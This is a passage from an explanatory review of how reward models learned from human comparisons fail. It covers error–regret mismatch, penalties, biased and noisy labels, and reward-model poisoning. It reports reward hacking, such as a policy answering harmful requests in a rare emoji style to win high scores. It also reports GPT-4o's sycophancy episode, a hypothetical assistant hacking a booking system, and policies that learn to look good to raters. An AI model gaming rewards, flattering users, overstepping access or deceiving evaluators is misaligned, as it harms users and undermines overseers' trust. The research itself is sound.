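The experiments partly support the view that poor data caused these failures. Someone who knew about the spoon could add a few clips of it behind the patient's head, and the wrong reward would no longer fit the data. But the experiments also show that the extra data have to break the pattern the wrong reward relies on.

More data of the same kind often helps little. Hwang and colleagues increased their dataset from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task and found only marginal gains for standard methods. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, for policies whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Training gives weight to an irrelevant feature if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if it is correlated with a relevant feature.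 Both conditions depend on which comparisons people make, not how many. Three of the researchers, Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), add in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that the result holds even with unlimited data and no mislabelled pairs. The more favourable theorem from Skalse and colleagues assumes that people compare every possible pair, including those that would show the feature is irrelevant.

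More varied training data reduce the error but leave much of it. Hwang and colleagues trained one reward model on four tasks, with the larger cube red in two of them and blue in the other two. With camera images and swapped colours, accuracy rose from 17% to 53% at picking and from 5% to 59% at pulling. When they also supplied a reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger", accuracy reached at least 96% on all four tasks. Their method represents the reason as a direction in the reward model's internal description of a trajectory and trains the model to account for the choice along that direction. The method still helped when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. The researchers generated both labels and reasons automatically, and people's stated reasons would be less reliable.

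Collecting comparisons of the current policy's behaviour is another way to get variety, but the results are mixed. Christiano and colleagues found these comparisons essential. Tien and colleagues repeatedly labelled ten trajectories from the latest policy, then updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low but the policy was still poor.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, got a better result with a robot that searches for actions its reward model scores highly. With 500 comparisons of recorded behaviour, the robot earned 504 points on a drawer-opening task, compared with 898 for the simple imitation policy from which its search began. Using 2,000 comparisons raised its score to 948. Replacing half of the original 500 with comparisons of the robot's own behaviour raised it to 834, which was most of the gain from using four times as many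 comparisons. On a plate-sliding task, the robot earned 319 points with 2,000 comparisons of recorded behaviour, compared with 1,111 for the imitation policy.

Other researchers try to improve the features instead. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* separates the factors that determine the true reward from others, such as length, and keeps those others out of the reward model. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that an algorithm can recover the relevant factors without measurements of the irrelevant ones, provided their assumptions about how the data arise hold. They report more robust reward models on synthetic and real data.

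The gains from removing distractors in Reacher support this approach, but the spoon example shows its limit. Both candidate rewards in that example depend on the spoon's position, which is relevant, and they differ only for positions outside the recorded range. An algorithm that correctly identified position as the relevant factor would still have no evidence about how to reward positions behind the head. It could select minus the distance only because of a built-in assumption, or because it had learned from other data that mouths are at the front.

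Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue for targeted interventions rather than relying on whatever comparisons are available. One example is tie training, in which developers add pairs that are equally good but differ in an irrelevant feature, and label each pair a tie. For the feeding robot, that could mean comparing the spoon at −2 with the spoon at +2. A reward equal to minus the distance predicts an even split, with a loss of 0.69. A reward equal to the signed position predicts a 98% preference for +2, with a loss of 2.02, so training now moves the model away from it.

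*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a small language model that recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined most of a hotel's value, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, were only correlated with it in training. The researchers then reversed that correlation. The model picked the better hotel 75% of the time when the training data included 500 randomly chosen ties, and 92% of the time when it included 500 ties on which the original model had most strongly preferred one side.

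They could build these ties because they had decided in advance which details were irrelevant. With real preferences, someone has to judge that two items are equally good, and that judgement may contain the same mistake as the original labels. A reply in the LessWrong comments on *Tie training* acknowledges this limit. If the best available judgement comes from careful inspection, ties can reduce the weight on how good an answer looks at a glance, but they cannot correct errors that careful inspection also misses.

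## Why an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

Extra comparisons help when they contradict the wrong reward, but developers rarely know in advance which wrong reward to contradict. A guarantee that a certain accuracy, on data of a certain breadth, always leads to a good policy would help them more. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a guarantee exists whenever the data cover everything, but that it usually requires an accuracy nobody could reach.

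Their name for the failure is *error–regret mismatch*: a reward model has low error on its data, yet the policy that maximises its scores has high regret. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best possible result, as a fraction of the gap between the best and the worst:

Reg(π) = [max J − J(π)] / [max J − min J]

Here J(π) is the expected total true reward of policy π, and the maximum and minimum run over all policies. If the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns 0, a policy that earns 7 has a regret of 0.3.

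### The policy decides what the reward model has to score

A network that classifies X-rays does not influence which X-rays it receives next. If the training images and later images are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution, and there are enough training images, low error in training implies low error in use. A network that misclassifies 1% of its test images will misclassify about 1% of the images it receives in a hospital.

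Lukas Fluri explains in a summary of the work that this reasoning holds for reward models only until policy training begins. Training moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. A reward model that is wrong about 1% of the behaviour in its data can therefore be wrong about nearly everything the trained policy does. This is how the Reacher arm learned to spin despite its reward model's high test accuracy.

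### Safe and unsafe data

Let D be the distribution of the training data, which gives each state–action pair its share. For a chatbot, a pair is a prompt together with an answer. Developers choose a permitted error ε and a regret limit L. Fluri and colleagues then consider three properties:

1. The reward model has low expected error: the average of |R̂ − R| / range R over D is at most ε, where R is the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and range R the gap between the highest and lowest true rewards.
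2. The policy is optimal for R̂, after subtracting a penalty if training uses one.
3. The policy's regret under R is below L.

The data distribution is *safe* if the first two properties guarantee the third for every possible reward model. A single counterexample makes it *unsafe*, however unlikely training is to produce that reward model.

Suppose, as a toy case, that a chatbot receives one harmful request and can give three answers: a refusal worth 1, a harmful answer in plain English worth 0, and a harmful answer in an odd style, also worth 0. To rank a harmful answer first, the reward model must overrate it, underrate the refusal, or both, by a total of at least 1. The average error is smallest when all the error is on whichever of those two answers is rarer in the data. The data are therefore safe exactly when each of the three answers makes up more than ε of them. With ε at 5%, a split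 of 80%, 10% and 10% is safe, while 90%, 8% and 2% is unsafe.

Fluri and colleagues prove that, when training uses no penalty, safety is always equivalent to meeting a set of linear conditions like these. They can compute the conditions for small examples but not for realistic tasks, because the conditions depend on the true reward and on every bad policy.

They measure error in the rewards, whereas human feedback usually consists of comparisons. They show that when this error is small, the error is also small under many common training objectives, including the one for comparisons. The reward models in their counterexamples would therefore also predict people's choices well, so the negative results also apply to learning from comparisons.

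### Full coverage and its price

The encouraging theorem applies to any task with finitely many states and actions, as long as every state–action pair has positive probability in the data. For any regret limit above zero, there is then a permitted average error small enough to make the data safe. Every pair counts towards this average, so as the permitted error shrinks, the reward model has to approach the true reward on every pair. Eventually the remaining errors are too small to make a bad policy score higher than the good ones.

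The guarantee holds if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range J / range R) × min D × L

where range J is the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies, γ is the discount factor, and min D is the probability of the rarest state–action pair. Discounted totals cannot differ by more than range R / (1 − γ), so the factors involving γ and the two ranges multiply to at most 1/√2. At best, then, the permitted error is min D × L / √2.

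Suppose the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1. The permitted error is at most

0.000001 × 0.1 / 1.414 ≈ 0.00000007

or about 7 in 100 million. On a reward scale from 0 to 100, the reward model could be wrong by seven millionths of a point on average.

The limit has to be this strict because a small average error can include a large error on a rare pair. If an average error of 7 in 100 million came entirely from a pair with a probability of one in a million, the error on that pair would be 7% of the reward range. In a task with a single decision, if the policy picks action a instead of the best action b, the reward model must have scored a at least as highly as b. The true loss is then at most the sum of the errors on a and b. Weighted by their probabilities, those errors add up to at most ε, so unweighted they add up to at most ε / min D. In the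 example, that is 0.07, which is within the regret limit of 0.1.

A better proof could not loosen the limit much. Fluri and colleagues show that it is tight up to a factor of √2, so no general guarantee could allow an error of more than about 10 in 100 million. Developers could not check such accuracy with an ordinary test set, because 100,000 randomly drawn answers have about a 90% chance of containing no example of something that occurs once in a million.

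A probability of one in a million is a generous assumption for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Under any data distribution, at least one of them has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, and the permitted error is even smaller.

### A rare style of harmful answer

In practice, developers' data and budget fix the reward model's error, ε. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data are unsafe at that error if some policy has regret of at least L and its entire behaviour makes up less than ε of the data.

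The proof constructs a reward model that agrees with the true reward everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits. On those pairs, the model gives the highest true reward in the task. These pairs make up less than ε of the data, and the error on each is at most the full reward range, so the average error, as a fraction of that range, is below ε. But the bad policy gets the top score at every step, so no other policy can score higher. All of the model's scores are within the normal range, so a check for unusually high scores would not find the fault.

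One illustration is a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. The reward model learns from examples to score refusals high and harmful answers low. But some styles of harmful answer are very rare in the data, such as answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the answers to harmful requests in the data has this style. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correct score is 0.9 for a good refusal and 0 for a harmful answer. The reward model scores everything correctly except the emoji answers, to which it gives 1. Its average error is 0.0001, which most developers would consider excellent. Yet the policy that maximises its scores answers every harmful request in full in the emoji style, because those answers score higher than refusals.

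This result is compatible with the encouraging theorem. Given data with full coverage, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees a good policy, but for a given level of error, some data with full coverage are still too thin in places to guarantee one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives regret bounds for a policy that takes the highest-scoring action and for a pessimistic policy that marks down poorly supported scores. The pessimistic policy needs good data only on what the best policy would do.

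### Too many styles for any dataset

Developers who discover the emoji problem can add examples of it, but that leaves a smaller share of the dataset for other styles. Suppose harmful answers can come in 50 languages and 40 kinds of formatting, which gives 2,000 styles. However the developers divide their data, at least one style makes up no more than 0.0005 of it. If the permitted error is 0.001, the earlier result applies to that style, so every possible data distribution is unsafe.

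The general result applies when at least 1/ε policies each have regret of L or more and no two of them ever visit the same state–action pair. Fluri and colleagues consider this fairly common, since each style of harmful answer can supply one such policy. Developers can avoid the result only by reducing the error, ε. More data may do that, even though it cannot increase every style's share of the data. With 2,000 styles, the error would have to fall below 0.0005, and with more styles it would have to be lower still.

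### What a penalty changes

Policy training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with full coverage and a small enough error, the trained policy has less regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already the best under the true reward and the penalty combined. This guarantee is weaker than the previous one, because a policy can have less regret than a poor starting policy and still have a lot.

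The negative result still holds with the penalty. The data are unsafe if the behaviour of some deterministic policy with a regret of 1 makes up at most ε / (1 + C) of them, where C is a finite number that depends on the task, the penalty and the regret limit. The proof again raises the learned reward on the bad policy's behaviour, this time until it outweighs the penalty. This takes larger errors, so the behaviour has to be rarer to keep the average error within ε.

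A separate theorem covers the standard method for training chatbots, which uses comparisons of the starting policy's answers, the Bradley–Terry model and a KL penalty. The data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer to which the starting policy gives a sufficiently low probability. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why the rarity of a bad answer offers little protection. Suppose the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, a harmful answer should score 0, and every other answer scores 1.

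| Starting probability of the harmful answer | Score it needs to reach 90% | Average error this adds |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 2.6 | 2.6 in a million |
| One in a billion | 3.3 | 3.3 in a billion |

If the answer is a thousand times rarer, the score it needs rises by only 0.7, but the error needed to produce that score adds almost 800 times less to the average error.

Both scores lie above the normal range, so capping the reward model's output would help here. With scores between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the best policy cannot make any answer more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was at the start. An answer that began at one in a million would reach about 2% at most. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also recommend bounded rewards, but warn that a cap can distort the task. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive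 to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

The effect of the KL penalty depends on the distribution of the reward model's errors. If extreme errors are common enough (a *heavy-tailed* distribution), some policies receive an arbitrarily high learned reward while barely moving from the starting policy and gaining no true reward. If extreme errors are very rare and the errors are independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true reward, provided that the true reward has no upper limit.

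Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applied. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text also failed to find a way to raise the average score substantially with only a small KL divergence. A policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is evidence against the most extreme failure, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues think independence probably does not hold in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

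A different penalty reacts much more strongly to rare behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence, written χ², between the states and actions that two policies visit. If a policy raises an answer from one in a million to 90%, its KL divergence from the start is about 12, but its χ² divergence is about 810,000. They prove a lower limit on how much the true reward can change. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give a version that is easy to work with:

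change in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here r is the correlation between learned and true rewards on the starting policy's behaviour, and g is the gain in learned reward. Both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the starting policy. With r = 0.9, g = 1 and a χ² divergence of 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.46. If the policy needed a divergence of 10 to get the same gain, the true reward could fall by 0.41.

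This guarantee requires a known correlation and covers only policies that behave only in ways the starting policy sometimes does. Liu and colleagues note that the true reward can be arbitrarily bad for other behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on a language model, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. In a simulation of insulin treatment, however, training with the usual kind of KL penalty, which compares only the policies' actions, did not improve on the starting policy.

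### How far the worst case applies

The assumption about coverage is hard to dispute for language models. They assign most of their probability to a tiny fraction of possible answers, so almost every possible answer is rare, and some of the rare ones are bound to be harmful.

A reward model will not necessarily misjudge answers in a style it has rarely seen. The theory developed by Fluri and colleagues treats reward learning as a black box and allows the model to give such answers any score, but a real network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in 30 languages will probably penalise them in a thirty-first. They acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many of the errors seen in practice come from the failures they analyse. They call their results "weak evidence" that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

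A reward model that generalises well on average can still produce a bad policy, because policy training searches for high scores and can exploit a single mistake. Suppose each of 2,000 response styles has a 0.1% chance of getting a badly inflated score, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 86%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and the chance would be lower if they tended to occur together.

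The theory also assumes that training finds the best policy for the learned reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). They study policy gradient, the usual family of training methods, which strengthens an answer in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. If a reward model is wrong only about answers that are improbable enough at the start of training, the trained policy stays close to the one the true reward would have produced.

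The longer training lasts, the more improbable the answers must be. In the simplified model, with standard-sized features, the largest possible errors and a permitted difference of 1% between the two policies, the limit on their probability is about 5 in 10 million after one unit of training time and about 2 in 100 billion after two. The protection therefore applies to short training but shrinks exponentially as training continues, and the proof covers only a simple policy with one prompt and exact gradients.

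They also show that some errors help. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, and a much more common answer is worth 0.8. Training on the true reward can get stuck on the common answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the common answer −1 steers the policy to the best answer sooner. Average error, whether low or high, is therefore a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be.

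An accurate reward model can also lead to a bad policy, even without gaps in the data, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is then very slow, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. When the variance of the scores is a thousand times smaller, their lower bound on training time is ten times higher. The policy is bad because training has hardly changed it, whereas error–regret mismatch gets worse as optimisation succeeds.

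### What evidence would decide it

Direct measurements suggest that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. More accurate reward models generally led to lower regret, but models with similar accuracy led to quite different regret. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when reinforcement learning optimised the policy against it. The reward models' errors came from flipped labels rather than missing data, so the experiment could not test the role of coverage.

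Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 existing reward models and found a weaker link between accuracy and the gain in true reward. They used another reward model to simulate the true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently improve the correlation.

*Fidelity Regret* (2026) reports a more suitable experiment, although it used the score from a low-compute simulator instead of a learned reward. The researchers calculated the regret exactly before any optimisation, then had language models propose designs and improve them using the score. Average regret rose from 0.602 after one round of refinement to 0.742 after five, but only when the models could see the score. As a control, the researchers judged the same designs by two standards. Under the standard for which the exact calculation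 predicted a regret of 0.771, more optimisation raised the observed regret from 0.558 to 0.674. Under the other, for which it predicted zero, observed regret fell from 0.313 to 0.199.

A similar test for reward models would need a task with a known true reward and deliberate gaps in the data. Researchers would train many reward models to the same low error from different random starts, optimise a policy against each, and count how often regret was high. They would then move some comparisons into the gaps, keeping the total number of comparisons and the average error the same, and repeat the training. If regret fell, poor coverage would be the cause. If regret was already low in nearly every run with the gaps, the worst case would matter little in practice.

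Fluri and colleagues also suggest that their theory might explain jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse. Developers could check this on their own systems by scoring the resulting answers with the reward model used in training, the same check as for InstructGPT's advice on stealing. High scores for answers that human judges reject would fit the theory, especially if similar answers were rare in the comparisons.

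## How the quality of preference data changes the learned reward

The theory of coverage shows that a reward model can fail even when every label is correct. In practice, many labels are also wrong or based on incomplete information, and the kind of fault often matters more than the number of bad labels.

| Fault in the data | Effect on the learned reward | Does more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|
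| Random errors | Differences shrink, but the order survives | Yes |
| A bias that raters share | The bias becomes part of the reward | No |
| Disagreement between people | Opposing preferences merge into one score | No |
| Narrow sampling | Scores outside the sample are guesses | No |
| A partial view of what happened | Looking good earns reward, whatever the result | No |

### Random errors

Suppose a rater would choose answer A over answer B with probability p, and careless slips reverse a share e of all labels. A wins if the rater chose it and the label survived, which has probability p(1 − e), or if the rater chose B and a slip reversed the label, which has probability (1 − p)e. The total is

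(1 − 2e)p + e

With an error rate e of 0.2, a preference of 0.88 becomes about 0.73. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this shrinks the reward gap from 2 to about 1, but the better answer still scores higher, as it will for any e below 0.5. The errors mainly increase the number of labels needed. For a close pair, the preference is now only 0.6 times as far from 50% as before, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

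Random errors can still lead to a wrong decision, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. If e is 0.2, no answer can be expected to win more than 80% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. Suppose half a spoonful of food is worth 1.5 more than a spill, a full spoonful is worth 4 more, and people compare each only with a spill. The inferred values are then 0.80 and 1.32. A fast movement that delivers a full spoonful half the time and otherwise spills is worth 2 on average, more than the 1.5 of a slow movement that always delivers half a spoonful. Under the learned reward, the fast movement is worth only 0.66 and the slow one 0.80, so the slow one is chosen. Developers who know the error rate can prevent this by building the formula into the loss. Christiano and colleagues did this with an e of 0.05 to allow for random answers.

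Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the effect of wrong labels in nine Atari games. A program labelled 6,800 pairs of clips by the game's score, but gave the wrong label at a fixed rate. Human contractors in the same project mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. Error rates in that range had little effect on most games but did significant damage in Montezuma's Revenge. Many pairs of clips from that game contain no points, so the reward model probably had too few informative labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

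Noise did much more harm to the robots that Tien and colleagues trained. The formula describes the labels on average, not what a network will learn from a few hundred trajectories. It also assumes that raters are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair. If most raters miss a certain factual error, e is above 0.5 for the pairs that contain it, and the learned reward ranks the wrong answer higher.

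### Biases that raters share

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point more than a flattering wrong one, but raters unknowingly add 1.5 points for flattery. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with

apparent reward = true reward + bias

so the correct answer wins only about 38% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the uncertainty in that figure is about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is about half a point. The extra data give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. Held-out comparisons from the same raters would share the bias.

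The contractors in the Atari experiments introduced biases of this kind while trying to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Human labels produced clearly worse play than the program's labels in these three games, although Ibarz and colleagues attribute part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge to random mistakes. In most other games the two kinds of label did about equally well, and in Beamrider human labels did better.

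OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after biased feedback contributed to a similar problem. It finished releasing the new version of GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The model had become more flattering, and it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had already conceded that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

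The tests before release did not detect the flattery. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured it. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it probably had the same bias as the training signal. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI's account is an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

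### Intended and unintended features

Researchers can look for biases by measuring which features of an answer raise its score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL* for a dataset of 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless. They had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, mark each text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the targets. They called the other 17 "spoiler features", meaning features that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive tone.

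They then estimated how much each feature added to the scores of an open reward model before and after training on the dataset. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training moved the reward towards the intended features but did not remove the unintended effect of eloquence.

After training, the reward model still ranked 26% of the pairs differently from the human labels. Some of those labels may have been wrong. Where GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as labelled both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked the opposite way both times. The two models could share a bias, though, and many pairs differed little. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of them.

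Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13%. This effect is small, but changing the tone should not have affected agreement at all.

Faulty labels do not explain all of the errors on this dataset. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on it, and none reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they also supplied each answer's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and signs of refusal, the best result rose to 0.84. The labels therefore contained information that the models had missed. But some of that information may be the raters' bias, for instance towards long answers,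 and using length to predict the raters' choices does not necessarily make a model better at measuring quality.

### Harmful labels in one subject

A biased set of labels can change a reward model's judgements on subjects those labels don't cover. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two strong open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or personal finance. In each pair, the label favoured plausible but harmful advice over sound advice. One preferred answer told the parent of a two-year-old who had just had a first seizure that emergency care was usually unnecessary.

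They tested the models on 799 new pairs of answers from eight subjects, including law, sport and home repairs. A different language model wrote the pairs, so that a familiar writing style could not explain the results. Before the extra training, the Llama-based reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. After medical training, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from the seven subjects it had not trained on. After financial training, it did so in 97%.

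Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same 1,000 pairs. They trained some to imitate the harmful answers and others on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer across all 799 pairs, with a range where results differed between the two training subjects.

| Model | Built on Llama | Built on Qwen |
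|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 25% | 23% |
| Language model after imitation | 54–56% | 46–47% |
| Language model after direct preference optimisation | 67–71% | 30–31% |
| Reward model before training | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model after training | 88–98% | 92–96% |

The comparison is imperfect because the starting points differed and language models do not output a score, so Puri and Prakash measured which answer they gave the higher probability per token. Even so, the reward models changed much more than the language models. Despite their altered preferences, the language models trained by direct preference optimisation gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses to eight open-ended questions.

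A control experiment suggests why reward models are so easily trained to prefer harmful advice. The researchers trained the Llama-based model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The average score gap between sound and harmful advice fell from 37 points to 3, but sound advice still scored higher in about 90% of pairs. When the labels favoured harmful advice, the gap also collapsed and then reversed, leaving harmful advice about 3 points ahead. Narrow training of any kind seems to bring the scores close together, after which a small further change can reverse their order. The experiment does not establish that the collapse is necessary for the reversal.

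Standard tests would detect this change only weakly. The Llama-based model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a common benchmark for reward models, fell from 83.8 to about 79, still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. The reversal was also incomplete. On pairs of answers to broad questions, such as what the model would wish for, the altered models scored the harmful answer higher in only 17% or 37% of cases, depending on the training subject.

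These 1,000 pairs made up the entire last training stage, so the result does not mean that 1,000 bad pairs scattered among millions would have the same effect. The researchers also did not train a policy on the altered reward models. The most direct risk is to developers who download a reward model that someone else has modified.

### People who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a long one by 2 points, and 40% prefer the long one by the same amount. With a 2-point preference, a rater picks the preferred answer 88% of the time, so the short answer wins 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 58% of the time. A single group that preferred the short answer by 2 points but had 40% of its labels reversed would give the same figure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists mistakes and disagreement together as label noise. Nobody can separate the two without a record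 of who gave each label.

The merged reward favours the short answer by about 0.3. If training uses a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely before training, the best policy gives the short answer about 96% of the time. Although the raters were split 60–40, the minority gets the long answer it prefers only about 4% of the time.

Much of the disagreement in real datasets seems to have causes other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and found that most cases came from causes such as unclear tasks or differences over style. Standard Bradley–Terry reward models failed to account for these disagreements. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of answers, and agreement on individual pairs ranged from 40% to 100%. These figures do not show how common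 disagreement is, because the researchers chose nearly all the pairs on the grounds that AI judges disagreed about them.

Individuals are inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined scores that people gave to answers in two datasets. In PRISM, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. In PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of that variation may be reasonable, since similar prompts can deserve different answers, but some may come from changes in the rater. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shifts in a rater's state can cause systematic errors that developers usually treat as noise. This is difficult to test because datasets often lack reliable rater identities and records of who received which task.

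When raters disagree, the remedy depends on whether some are mistaken or they want different things. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes statistical methods, dating back to the 1970s, that estimate how reliable each rater is and infer one correct label. These methods suit factual questions, but on matters of taste they risk treating members of a minority as unreliable. Its alternative is to train AI judges to predict the whole distribution of human judgements, so that a 60–40 split remains visible. Someone still has to decide what a policy should do with the split. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that the same person may accept several answers, which is information lost when developers select one answer as the target.

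### Fewer labels or better ones

If bias does not average out, adding more data from the same sources should help little. The clearest evidence is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the reward models that Puri and Prakash later altered. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered public comparisons from more than 40 sources and tested training with and without quality control. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model. But a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked pairs (1.8% of an early version of the dataset), beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

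To check the labels, people first verified a small set under strict rules. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the verified ones as examples. The process focused on pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. The researchers also reversed the labels on many of the pairs they had rejected and returned those pairs to the training data. This consistently improved the results, which implies that many of the rejected labels were systematically wrong rather than merely uninformative.

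In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the resources available to the human raters. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks, then added labels from the same raters under three conditions.

| What the raters had | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Guidance on what a good answer to that prompt needs | 1.1 |
| Guidance plus search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 3.2 |

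The gain from unaided labels is within the 0.6-point variation between the three sets of pairs, so these labels may not have helped at all. The raters were the same people throughout, which suggests that their access to evidence mattered more than their care or ability.

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to check the labels in five open preference datasets. In four of them, the model agreed with the recorded preference on only 70–80% of pairs. The researchers then combined selected pairs from all five into a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and language models trained on this mixture did better on key benchmarks. The result concerns direct preference optimisation rather than separate reward models, and the reward model used to check the labels also makes errors.

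Quantity still matters once the labels are good. Performance in the Skywork project kept rising as the researchers added checked pairs, and the final models used 26 million of them. But both projects relied mainly on benchmarks, which give only limited evidence of how a policy trained on the resulting reward will behave.

### Judgements from a partial view

Careful, unbiased raters will still reward the wrong thing if they cannot see what happened. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of an assistant asked to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees only a confirmed table and gives a thumbs-up.

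Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what the standard method learns from such raters. They assume that a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what might have happened, and judges the average value of those possibilities. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns

apparent value = average true value of what the rater believes may have happened

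A policy trained on this reward maximises how good its behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same observations. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of two failures relative to the truly best one.

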